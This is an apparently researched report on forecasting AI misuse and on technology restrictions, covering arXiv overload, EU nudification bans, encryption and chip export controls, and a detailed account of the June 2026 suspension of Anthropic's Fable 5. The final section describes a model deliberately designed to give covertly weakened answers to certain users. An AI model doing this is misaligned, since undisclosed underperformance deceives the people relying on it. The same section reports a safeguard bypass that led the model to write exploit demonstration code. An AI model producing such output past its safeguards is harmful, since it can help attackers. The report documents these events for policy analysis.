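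The least direct response to Mythos may have been diplomatic. On 24 April a US Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda when President Trump met President Xi. The two governments had held only one official dialogue on AI, in May 2024. Geopolitechs describes Mythos as a very important reason for the change. It also says that if the United States slows its own developers for safety's sake, it will want China to do the same, a motive that any strong US model would have created. Mythos probably made the subject more urgent, but Chinese developers were already catching up, and experts from the two countries had never stopped meeting.

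No wave of attacks had followed by the time of Epoch AI's review. This is weak evidence about whether the warnings were right, because Anthropic limited the release to prevent such attacks. A better test would be whether attacks rise once similar models become widely available. That wider availability began in June with the release of Fable 5.

### AI-assisted papers

The low-grade content that OpenAI failed to predict in 2019 has since reached science. arXiv is the largest server for preprints, papers that researchers share before peer review. Volunteers check that each submission is genuine research, but they don't review it in depth.

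*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew by just under 10 per cent a year before 2024 and by about 40 per cent a year afterwards. At the old rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 in September 2026. The other 15,700 or so are a rough measure of what changed, though not all of them are bad papers, since AI also helps careful researchers work faster.

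It is easy to report such a surge too early. In February 2026, *Looks Like it is Happening…* (Woit, 2026) reported that papers in one branch of theoretical physics had nearly doubled in a year. A reader pointed out that Woit had counted papers by the date of their latest revision. When he recounted by original submission date, the increase was between 5 and 13 per cent.

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told the journalist Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors were sending in many poor papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time. These authors were mostly not fraudsters, but their submissions could delay other people's papers by days or weeks. Even an absurd paper takes time because somebody has to open it. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) reports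 that arXiv has between 150 and 300 moderators for about 1,300 submissions a day.

arXiv tightened its rules four times in about a year. It stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science, then required new authors to get an endorsement from an established one. In May 2026 it introduced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). On 1 October arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month.

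The next day the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would get around the limit. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so a team of ten could still post twenty papers a month by taking turns. Submissions rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

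This rise of about 4 per cent could have happened without anyone evading the cap, because more people may have submitted one or two papers each, which the cap allows. Without the cap, the total might have been higher still. To predict the effect, a forecaster would have needed to know how many of September's papers came from people who submitted more than two. arXiv also wanted to share its moderators' time more fairly and to gain time to improve its tools, so the length of the queue would be a better measure of success than the number of submissions.

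### Nudification apps and the EU ban

"Nudification" apps use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. This feared misuse did happen on a large scale, and it spread as Solaiman and colleagues had described, through simple tools that need no skill.

In January 2026, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, used its chatbot Grok to produce thousands of sexualised images of real women and girls. The European Commission ordered X to keep its records on Grok and later opened a formal investigation, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. Grok's developer, xAI, restricted the feature after criticism. EU lawmakers decided to ban the tools themselves as well as punish users. Insurance Journal (2026) links this shift to Grok and to how convincing AI images had become.

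Regulators were acting against nudification apps before the Grok scandal. A 2024 EU directive made it an offence to create nudified images of people without their consent. In 2025, Australia's online safety regulator got the provider of three popular nudification services to withdraw them from the country (Biometric Update's *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators*). That December, Britain announced a ban on the apps (Geo News' *UK banning deepfake AI nudification apps that have 'no reason to exist'*).

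The EU ban also depended on the AI Act already being open for amendment. The Commission had proposed changes in November 2025, mainly to simplify the Act. The lead members of the European Parliament left a ban out of their first draft, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*, and other groups then considered adding one. Grok probably explains why the EU acted in 2026 and why the ban won such wide support, but a forecaster would also have needed to know about the proposed amendments.

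When Parliament approved the ban on AI nudifiers in June, Soares (2026) warned in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* about how it would be enforced, and the warning proved correct, at least at first. The ban began to apply on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. That day, nine of the ten most visited nudification sites in the EU were still online, according to an analysis by the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation and the publication Indicator, summarised in Die Grünen's *Schilling/Grüne* (2026). The ten sites had received about 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. None of them refused the researchers' AI-generated test photo.

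Part of the problem was that some countries had no regulator to enforce the rules, which anyone could have checked before the ban began. Fifteen months after the deadline, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed one, and eleven other countries had only temporary regulators, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*.

One day is too short to judge a ban. The sites may also be more vulnerable than they look, because they depend on large companies. All ten use the internet services firm Cloudflare, eight let users log in with a Google account, and at least five take payments through companies such as Visa or PayPal. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the first day the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. If the companies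 the sites depend on cut them off, use could fall quickly even where no national regulator exists. Users might then move to open-weight image models on their own computers, which a ban on websites would hardly affect.

### Timing and overload

Forecasters were better at predicting which misuses would occur than when. OpenAI's 2019 list was accurate but years too early, and the warnings about LLaMA went beyond the evidence at the time. The timing was closer for Mythos Preview because people could test the model's abilities directly.

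Forecasters were worst at predicting harm that nobody intends. arXiv's moderators ran short of time because AI made papers easy to write, while a person still had to check each one. Security teams could face the same problem with the flaws that Mythos Preview finds, although Epoch AI notes that the model raises fewer false alarms than its predecessors. To anticipate such effects, a forecaster can ask who will have to deal with the output by hand and how much more of it they could handle.

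| Case | Prediction | Outcome | Effect missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Fake news, impersonation and spam | Little visible misuse in 2019; more came years later with better models | Low-grade content made for money |
| LLaMA | Spam, fraud and malware | Too little evidence of added risk by early 2024 | Use by Chinese military researchers |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Lower demand for AI chips | Nvidia recovered within months | Baidu's turn to open weights |
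| Mythos Preview | A leap in finding and exploiting flaws | Clear leap in exploits, unclear gain in finding flaws | Possible push towards US–China talks |
| arXiv cap | Teams will take turns to submit | Record submissions in October, cause unknown | Too early to tell |
| EU nudification ban | Unclear enforcement | Nine of the top ten sites online on the first day | Too early to tell |

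## What followed earlier restrictions

Governments usually say what they hope to achieve by restricting a technology, so people can later compare the goal with the result. It is harder to tell what would have happened without the restriction. The United States relaxed its controls on encryption exports in 2000, so there has been plenty of time to study their effects. Its controls on AI chips are only four years old, and the Pentagon acted against Anthropic in March 2026, so some effects of these measures may not have appeared yet.

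### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key can read it. Until the end of 1996, the US government classed most encryption software as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. The National Security Agency (NSA) wanted to keep reading the foreign communications it intercepted. The government hoped that customers abroad would settle for weak encryption, or for products whose keys it could obtain. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* recounts that the NSA also tried to introduce Clipper, a chipset that encrypted phone calls strongly, but the government would have held a copy of every key.

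Companies could export mass-market software fairly easily only if its encryption keys were 40 bits or shorter. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. In August 1995 a French researcher broke a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser by trying keys on about 120 workstations for eight days. Less than a year and a half later, a graduate student at Berkeley found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

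Software companies complied by weakening the encryption in their products, and this affected Americans too. Netscape offered users in the United States a browser with strong encryption, but they had to confirm where they lived before downloading it, and many took the weaker version. Lotus sold an international version of Notes with 64-bit keys but gave the NSA a way to recover 24 of the bits, leaving the agency only 40 to guess. Swedish officials and members of parliament who used the program learned of this from a newspaper in 1997.

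Foreign companies sold strong encryption that US companies could not. The German firm Brokat supplied banks with an add-on that gave US browsers strong encryption. Two programmers in Australia wrote a free encryption library that grew into OpenSSL, which much of the web still uses. The US company RSA Data Security later hired them and sold strong encryption through an Australian subsidiary. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

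Phil Zimmermann released his free encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon turned up abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. Later versions left the country legally as printed books, because the export rules did not cover source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, an academic history, describes the controls of the early 1990s as increasingly ineffective at stopping the spread of cryptography.

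Foreign programmers would have written some encryption software even without the controls, because academics had published the underlying mathematics since the 1970s. The count of 805 products doesn't measure how good they were or how many people used them. Brokat's add-on is better evidence of the controls' effect, since banks would have had little need for it if they could have bought a strong US browser.

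The government issued much looser rules on 14 January 2000. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, report that the industry saw them as a victory. Both worked for Sun Microsystems, which had planned to sell Russian-made encryption software to get around the controls. By then the Clinton administration had also dropped its push to control encryption inside the United States, according to *Regulating Contested Reality* in Technology's Stories.

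People disagree about how much relaxing the controls achieved. New America's *With Encryption Once Again under threat, OTI explores history* credits the change with creating the conditions for the internet economy's growth in the early 2000s. A cryptographer who had sued the government over the controls objects on the cr.yp.to blog (2024) that internet commerce was already booming by 1999. The timing supports the objection, but American shops and their American customers could always use strong encryption legally, so a domestic boom doesn't show how much harm the controls did elsewhere.

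It is still unclear whether the export controls on encryption achieved their aim. Exported software used weak encryption by default for most of a decade, and the NSA probably read messages that it could not otherwise have read. The published record likely makes the policy look worse than it was, because it includes the costs to software companies but not any intelligence successes, which are secret.

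One harm from the export limits on encryption appeared long after they were relaxed. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers into using the short keys those limits had required. Many web servers still accepted these keys, including the NSA website's. Breaking one took a few hours and about $100 of rented computing.

### The NSA's request to pause research

The NSA had also tried to influence research. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recounts conflicts over government control of information about cryptography, including at open scientific meetings. In the early 1980s, the agency and researchers tried a voluntary arrangement in which authors sent the NSA their papers before publication.

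In 2026 the NSA made a comparable request to AI companies. According to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the agency wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to leave this research to small, defined teams that coordinate closely with it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government about unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether all the companies paused.

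OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement on 5 December after separately finding weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings posed no immediate threat and did not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods, but the statement did not announce a pause.

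The statement cites Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Goldwasser accepts caution about disclosing discoveries but objects to slowing them down (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that cryptography becomes trustworthy by surviving attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and OpenAI and Anthropic want to continue their research, but these interests don't affect whether the argument is sound.

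Whether a pause helps depends on how an adversary would learn of the weaknesses. A pause wastes time that defenders need if foreign laboratories will soon find the weaknesses independently, but doing less research or guarding it better could help if they would mostly learn by theft. Independent work abroad mattered a lot in the 1990s. AI may be different because China is probably about a year behind, according to a passage quoted in Security Affairs' *Anthropic's Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*. Even then, a pause would gain a year at most. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and many organisations will surely take longer.

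The visible responses so far have mainly been to the discoveries. VandeHei reports that on 2 December the NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, sooner than even the companies had expected. According to thezvi's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Google and Mozilla announced plans the next day to move away from P-256, a widely used form of encryption. Outsiders could not respond to the request itself while it was secret, but they did respond to the secrecy, with rumours that the laboratories were hiding something circulating for a week before the NSA's warning.

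### Chip controls and the ways around them

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Officials wanted to keep the technology from China's military and preserve as large a US lead as possible. According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), the policy rested on a "chokepoint" assumption that whoever has the best chips will advance fastest, so withholding them preserves the lead.

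The US export rule covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia responded within weeks by selling versions with slower connections in China. The US government closed this gap a year later. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, which the government restricted in April 2025 and allowed again that summer.

Each warning of a tighter restriction gave Chinese companies a reason to hurry, and they bought what they could before it took effect. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that four of them had ordered $5 billion worth of the Nvidia chips they were still allowed to buy. China's share of machine sales at ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking equipment, rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to about half in early 2024. Part of that rise came from a backlog of old orders, which ASML could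 fill because other customers had postponed theirs.

Others smuggled chips, reportedly through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China this way in 2024. That range is too wide to be much help in judging how well the controls worked.

Chinese laboratories could also rent computing power abroad without importing anything. This was legal until the rule of 19 November 2026, which requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The government took four years to restrict this practice, although a well-informed customer could have pointed out the possibility at the start.

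Finally, the laboratories learned to use computing resources more efficiently. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution described their methods to a congressional committee in April. Many Chinese models activate only some of their parameters for each piece of text, and developers store the numbers less precisely to save memory. Chan (2026) says in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that US developers do such work too, but that it is much more central in China, largely out of necessity.

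Distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers, is another way to save computing power. In September 2026, the NSA and other US agencies warned that Chinese companies were distilling US models on an industrial scale (NSA, 2026). Chan thinks distillation should be stopped, but that it cannot fully explain the quality of Chinese models, since their developers have published genuine innovations.

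DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 of the chips that Nvidia had designed to fit the first rule, and its parent company had bought thousands of Nvidia's A100 chips before there was any rule. R1 became the standard example of how the controls had failed. It shows that a skilled laboratory could do well under controls with gaps, but it is much weaker evidence about how one would do under tight controls.

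### Did the controls slow China down?

Chinese models do lag behind US ones. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises a British and American government test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot released in July 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards, so ordinary users would have seen a smaller difference.

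Lower spending, as well as limited access to chips, may explain the lag. Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion on AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chinese start-ups would therefore have less computing power than their US rivals even in a free market. However, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

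Moonshot's reported reaction to the latest rule also suggests that chips matter. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the company expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad. This is a forecast about an extreme case, and Moonshot may have wanted to make the rule look harsh. If the forecast is roughly right, the earlier controls did less than they could have because they did not restrict rented computing.

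The opposing view is that the United States will lose its hold over China's AI industry because of the controls. Before 2023 Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips. Chan cites figures showing that Chinese manufacturers had nearly 41 per cent in 2025, about half of it Huawei's. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips this year, and its rival Cambricon plans to deliver 500,000.

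China was trying to make its own chips long before 2022. It founded its largest chipmaker, SMIC, in 2000, and in 2014 it set out a plan to lead the industry. The clearest effect of the controls was on demand, because Chinese AI companies had seen little reason to buy inferior local chips when they could get Nvidia's. Chinese regulators also contributed to the change. After the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 again in 2025, they questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia's loss of market share is therefore partly a direct effect of US rules and partly a result of China's response to them.

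The controls also held back Chinese chip production. Chinese factories cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, so they have to make leading chips with older equipment, which wastes more of each batch and raises costs. A prototype of a Chinese replacement exists, but commercial use is probably years away.

Chan concludes that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the medium and long term. This seems the best reading of the evidence, and it means that much of the argument is about timing. A few years' delay matters a lot if AI is about to improve itself rapidly and whoever leads at that point stays ahead, but much less if the competition lasts for decades and China ends up with a chip industry that US rules can't affect.

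The policy also cost US suppliers money. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion after the H20 restriction of April 2025, mostly for stock and orders it could no longer use. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critic's account from 2025, puts the cost of disruption across the industry at hundreds of billions of dollars, but that figure is hard to check. Nvidia still prospered. It would presumably have earned more with full access to China, but demand elsewhere was so strong that it found other buyers for some of the chips it couldn't sell there.

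### China's own export controls

China has answered with controls of its own. In 2023 it required export licences for gallium and germanium, metals used in electronics. In December 2024, one day after a new round of US chip controls, it banned their export to the United States, almost certainly in response.

Rare earths, which go into magnets for cars and weapons, are a less clear case. China introduced licences for them in April 2025, probably in response to the sweeping tariffs President Trump had announced two days earlier, although the Cairo Review counts China's rare-earth restrictions as retaliation for US technology controls. The connection with technology was closer that autumn. The United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in late September, and ten days later China announced much broader rare-earth controls. After Trump met President Xi at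 the end of October, both governments suspended these measures for a year, so retaliation had helped China get a restriction lifted, at least temporarily.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or APIs. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future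 of Chinese AI*.

The draft seems better suited to keeping unpublished know-how in China than to retaliating. It exempts the open models and online services that foreign users rely on, which a government trying to hurt those users would be unlikely to do. It also came out a month before the US rule on rented computing took effect. China did something similar in 2020, when an addition to its export list gave Beijing a say over any sale of TikTok's recommendation algorithm. Even so, the draft gives China a legal tool that it could use to retaliate later.

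### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It later asked Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February 2026. When the deadline passed, he announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. The formal notice followed in early March.

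The threat was supposed to make Anthropic give way. Officials argued that a supplier should not decide how the military operates, and punishing one company could also discourage others from setting terms. But Anthropic sued, and in August Defense One (2026) still described the two sides as locked in dispute.

Hours after the deadline, a rival, OpenAI, announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy, and the company added wording against domestic surveillance. OpenAI had held a Pentagon contract since the previous year and might have won the classified work anyway, though surely later.

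Consumers moved the other way, and Anthropic's Claude app reached the top of Apple's US download chart that weekend. The number of people deleting ChatGPT from their phones roughly quadrupled in a day, according to the data firm Sensor Tower. The dispute is the obvious cause because the change was so sudden, but Claude was already gaining users, and one day's deletions are weak evidence of how many people left ChatGPT for good.

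Business customers were more nervous. Anthropic told the courts in March that more than 100 of them had contacted it with doubts and that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue. It had reason to stress the damage because it was asking for an emergency order. Traders on prediction markets later expected the company to thrive, so either most of the losses never came or growth elsewhere offset them. Microsoft supported Anthropic in court and kept offering Claude to customers outside the Defense Department.

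Staff at rival companies also sided with Anthropic. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting its limits, and more than 30 backed its lawsuit. OpenAI's head of robotics resigned over the Pentagon deal. A forecaster who treated each company as a single actor would have missed these reactions, which may have influenced OpenAI's decision to amend its agreement.

Anthropic had to go to two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws. A judge in California blocked part of the government's action in late March. In April, an appeals court declined to suspend the parallel designation under the other law, and it upheld that designation five months later. The ban on Defense Department work therefore stands, with notable exceptions.

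Defense One reports that the NSA has carve-outs and already uses versions of Anthropic's Mythos, even though the agency is part of the Defense Department. Anthropic announced Mythos a month after the designation, so the Pentagon had tried to push out a supplier shortly before one of its own agencies wanted that supplier's new model.

### What the restrictions had in common

In all three disputes, the US government made exceptions to its own restrictions. It let companies export encryption with longer keys if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover the keys, it allowed some Nvidia chips back into China, and it let the NSA keep using Anthropic's models. Each restriction had deprived the government or an important US industry of something it valued. A forecaster should therefore ask who inside the restricting country needs what is being restricted, and expect them to seek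 an exemption.

People also turned to things that the controls on encryption and chips had narrowly left out, such as source code on paper, chips with slightly slower connections and data centres in Malaysia. Anyone could have found some of these gaps by reading the definitions and looking for similar things that remained legal. The Pentagon's ban named a single supplier, so it left less to exploit.

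Some substitutes appeared much sooner than others. OpenAI was ready to replace Anthropic within hours. A few good programmers could write strong encryption in a year or two. Chinese companies have spent far longer trying to match Nvidia's best chips and are still behind, because they need machines that only one company makes. An expert who chose encryption as the closest analogy for chip controls would probably have predicted, wrongly, that the controls would fail quickly.

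Only the chip restrictions drew serious retaliation, because their target was a powerful state that controlled materials the United States needed. Other governments had much less reason to retaliate over encryption, because many wanted to intercept messages themselves. In 1998 the United States and 32 other countries agreed on common limits on encryption software exports.

Competitors that grow up behind a restriction don't always last. Brokat lost its main advantage when US companies were allowed to export strong encryption, and it went bankrupt in 2001, though the dot-com collapse and some expensive acquisitions contributed heavily. Huawei, however, would probably survive the end of the chip controls, because the Chinese government is determined to keep it in business.

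## A documented case: the Fable 5 release and the order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted a leading AI model three days after its public release, then lifted the restriction 18 days later. The people involved left an unusually detailed record, with times as well as dates, which makes it easier to tell which actions were responses to the order and which were already planned.

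| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary government testing of advanced models |
| 3 June | The European Commission publishes its Technological Sovereignty Package |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected organisations |
| 10 June | Anthropic agrees to make a hidden limit on Fable 5 visible |
| 11 June | Amazon warns officials about a way round Fable 5's safeguards |
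| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| 13 June | The Chinese developer Z.ai starts to offer GLM-5.2 |
| 14 June | Security experts ask the government to lift the order |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
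| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

Some web pages give the wrong date for Fable 5's return. Tech Jack Solutions reported that the model had come back on 18 June with nationality checks, then corrected the mistake. Anyone who used that date to measure the suspension's effects would count its last 13 days as normal service.

### The executive order and the release

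The executive order gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary system for testing advanced models. According to *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to qualify.

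The text also rules out using that section to authorise a compulsory licence for AI models. Another clause preserves the powers that departments already have under other laws, so the text does not promise that releases won't be blocked. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 went mainly to members of Project Glasswing, with its limits on hacking removed. The most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request. If a classifier detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model through distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said at the launch that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

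Anthropic also admitted that the safeguards were imperfect. Outside testers had searched for over 1,000 hours without finding a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of harmful help. But the UK AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one in a short test, and Anthropic thought universal bypasses were probably impossible to rule out. So someone was likely to report at least a minor bypass soon after the launch.

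Anthropic also designed Fable 5 to give weakened answers, without telling the user, when it detected requests for help with building leading AI models. Anthropic disclosed this limit in a 319-page technical document and estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a backlash that began within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it supported the suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for this work while hindering everyone else.

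By the next day Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limit visible and to send flagged requests to Opus 4.8. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the limit altogether. Anthropic's rivals could already use the limit in their advertising two days before the government's order gave them a stronger selling point.

### Why the government acted

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and that must have made its warning harder to dismiss. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

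An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Anthropic did not take them down. It received the formal order at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national used either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a more specific worry that a Chinese organisation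 had already got access to Mythos, though it is unclear which organisation or how it did so.

Officials also blamed Anthropic's behaviour. They had told the company that this release would be the first test of the executive order, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government had acted "reluctantly". A White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate (quoted by the privacy association IAPP).

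People close to Anthropic dispute this. They say the company never refused to fix anything, and that the government knew about the release beforehand and did not object.

Anthropic gave its fullest reply in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

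If that is right, the bypass added almost no risk. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was disproportionate. Officials told FOX Business that the bypass unlocked the model's full hacking abilities, which would be far more serious. The public evidence favours Anthropic on this point. Still, officials had only about a day to decide, and they could reasonably have feared that more bypasses would follow.

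Anthropic's earlier warnings had also strengthened the case for government intervention. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that the company considered the model too dangerous to release without safeguards. If people could easily bypass those safeguards, the risk might justify government action, as it would with other technologies. The law firm Mishcon de Reya saw a tension between calling a model uniquely dangerous and saying that a bypass gave attackers nothing new. Both claims can be true if the bypass reached only the model's ordinary abilities, but officials had no quick way to establish that.

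Even some critics of the order thought Anthropic had handled it badly. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi denies that there was any real bypass but thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

### Lost access and the protests

A later event is strongly linked to the order if someone had to obey the order or gave it as their reason for acting. The link is moderate if the order probably changed the timing or form of something already planned, and weak if little besides timing connects the two.

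US users' loss of access is strongly linked to the order. The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government had asked for this result four hours earlier, so officials probably foresaw it and may have wanted it.

Customers could still use Opus 4.8, which limited the damage. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software had more to do, because their tools could send requests to the suspended model without any employee choosing it. The National Law Review advised them to find and reroute every connection to the model. Forrester's *Total Recall* advised customers to test fallback models before they needed them and to look into running models locally or using suppliers in other regions. Customers may not have followed this advice.

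The suspension hurt defenders more, because Mythos 5 was better at security work than anything else they could get. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026) that many companies were using Mythos to find vulnerabilities, and that the suspension left them less time to prepare for attackers with similar tools. Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back after two weeks, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for foreign partners on 30 June.

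The experts' letter of 14 June is also strongly linked to the order, which it asked the government to lift. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, led the group. According to SC Media, they argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Reuters counted more than 80 signatories and Bloomberg Government more than 100, presumably because people kept signing. The letter's effect is hard to judge because Anthropic's technical staff were already meeting officials almost every day.

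One customer, Legion LegalTech, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that the argument was serious. The department had apparently never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as an export, and Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate such use. The government's settlement with Anthropic did not resolve the legal question, so another such order remained possible.

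### Conditions for the models' return

The less protected model, Mythos 5, came back first. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from its licence requirement, while Fable 5 stayed offline for another five days. This makes sense if officials cared most about who used the models, since they could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public.

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported bypass in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so users got back a slightly less useful model than before. The order very likely led to this change, because Anthropic regarded the behaviour as routine defensive work and is unlikely to have accepted the extra false alarms so quickly without pressure.

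Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, report serious bypasses quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. These promises are only moderately linked to these events, because the executive order had already described early access and Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years.

The company also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of bypasses. The scale would score how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker would need and how easily others could discover the technique. The first criterion measures marginal risk. If the scale had been agreed by 12 June, officials and Anthropic might still have disagreed, but they would have been judging severity by the same criteria.

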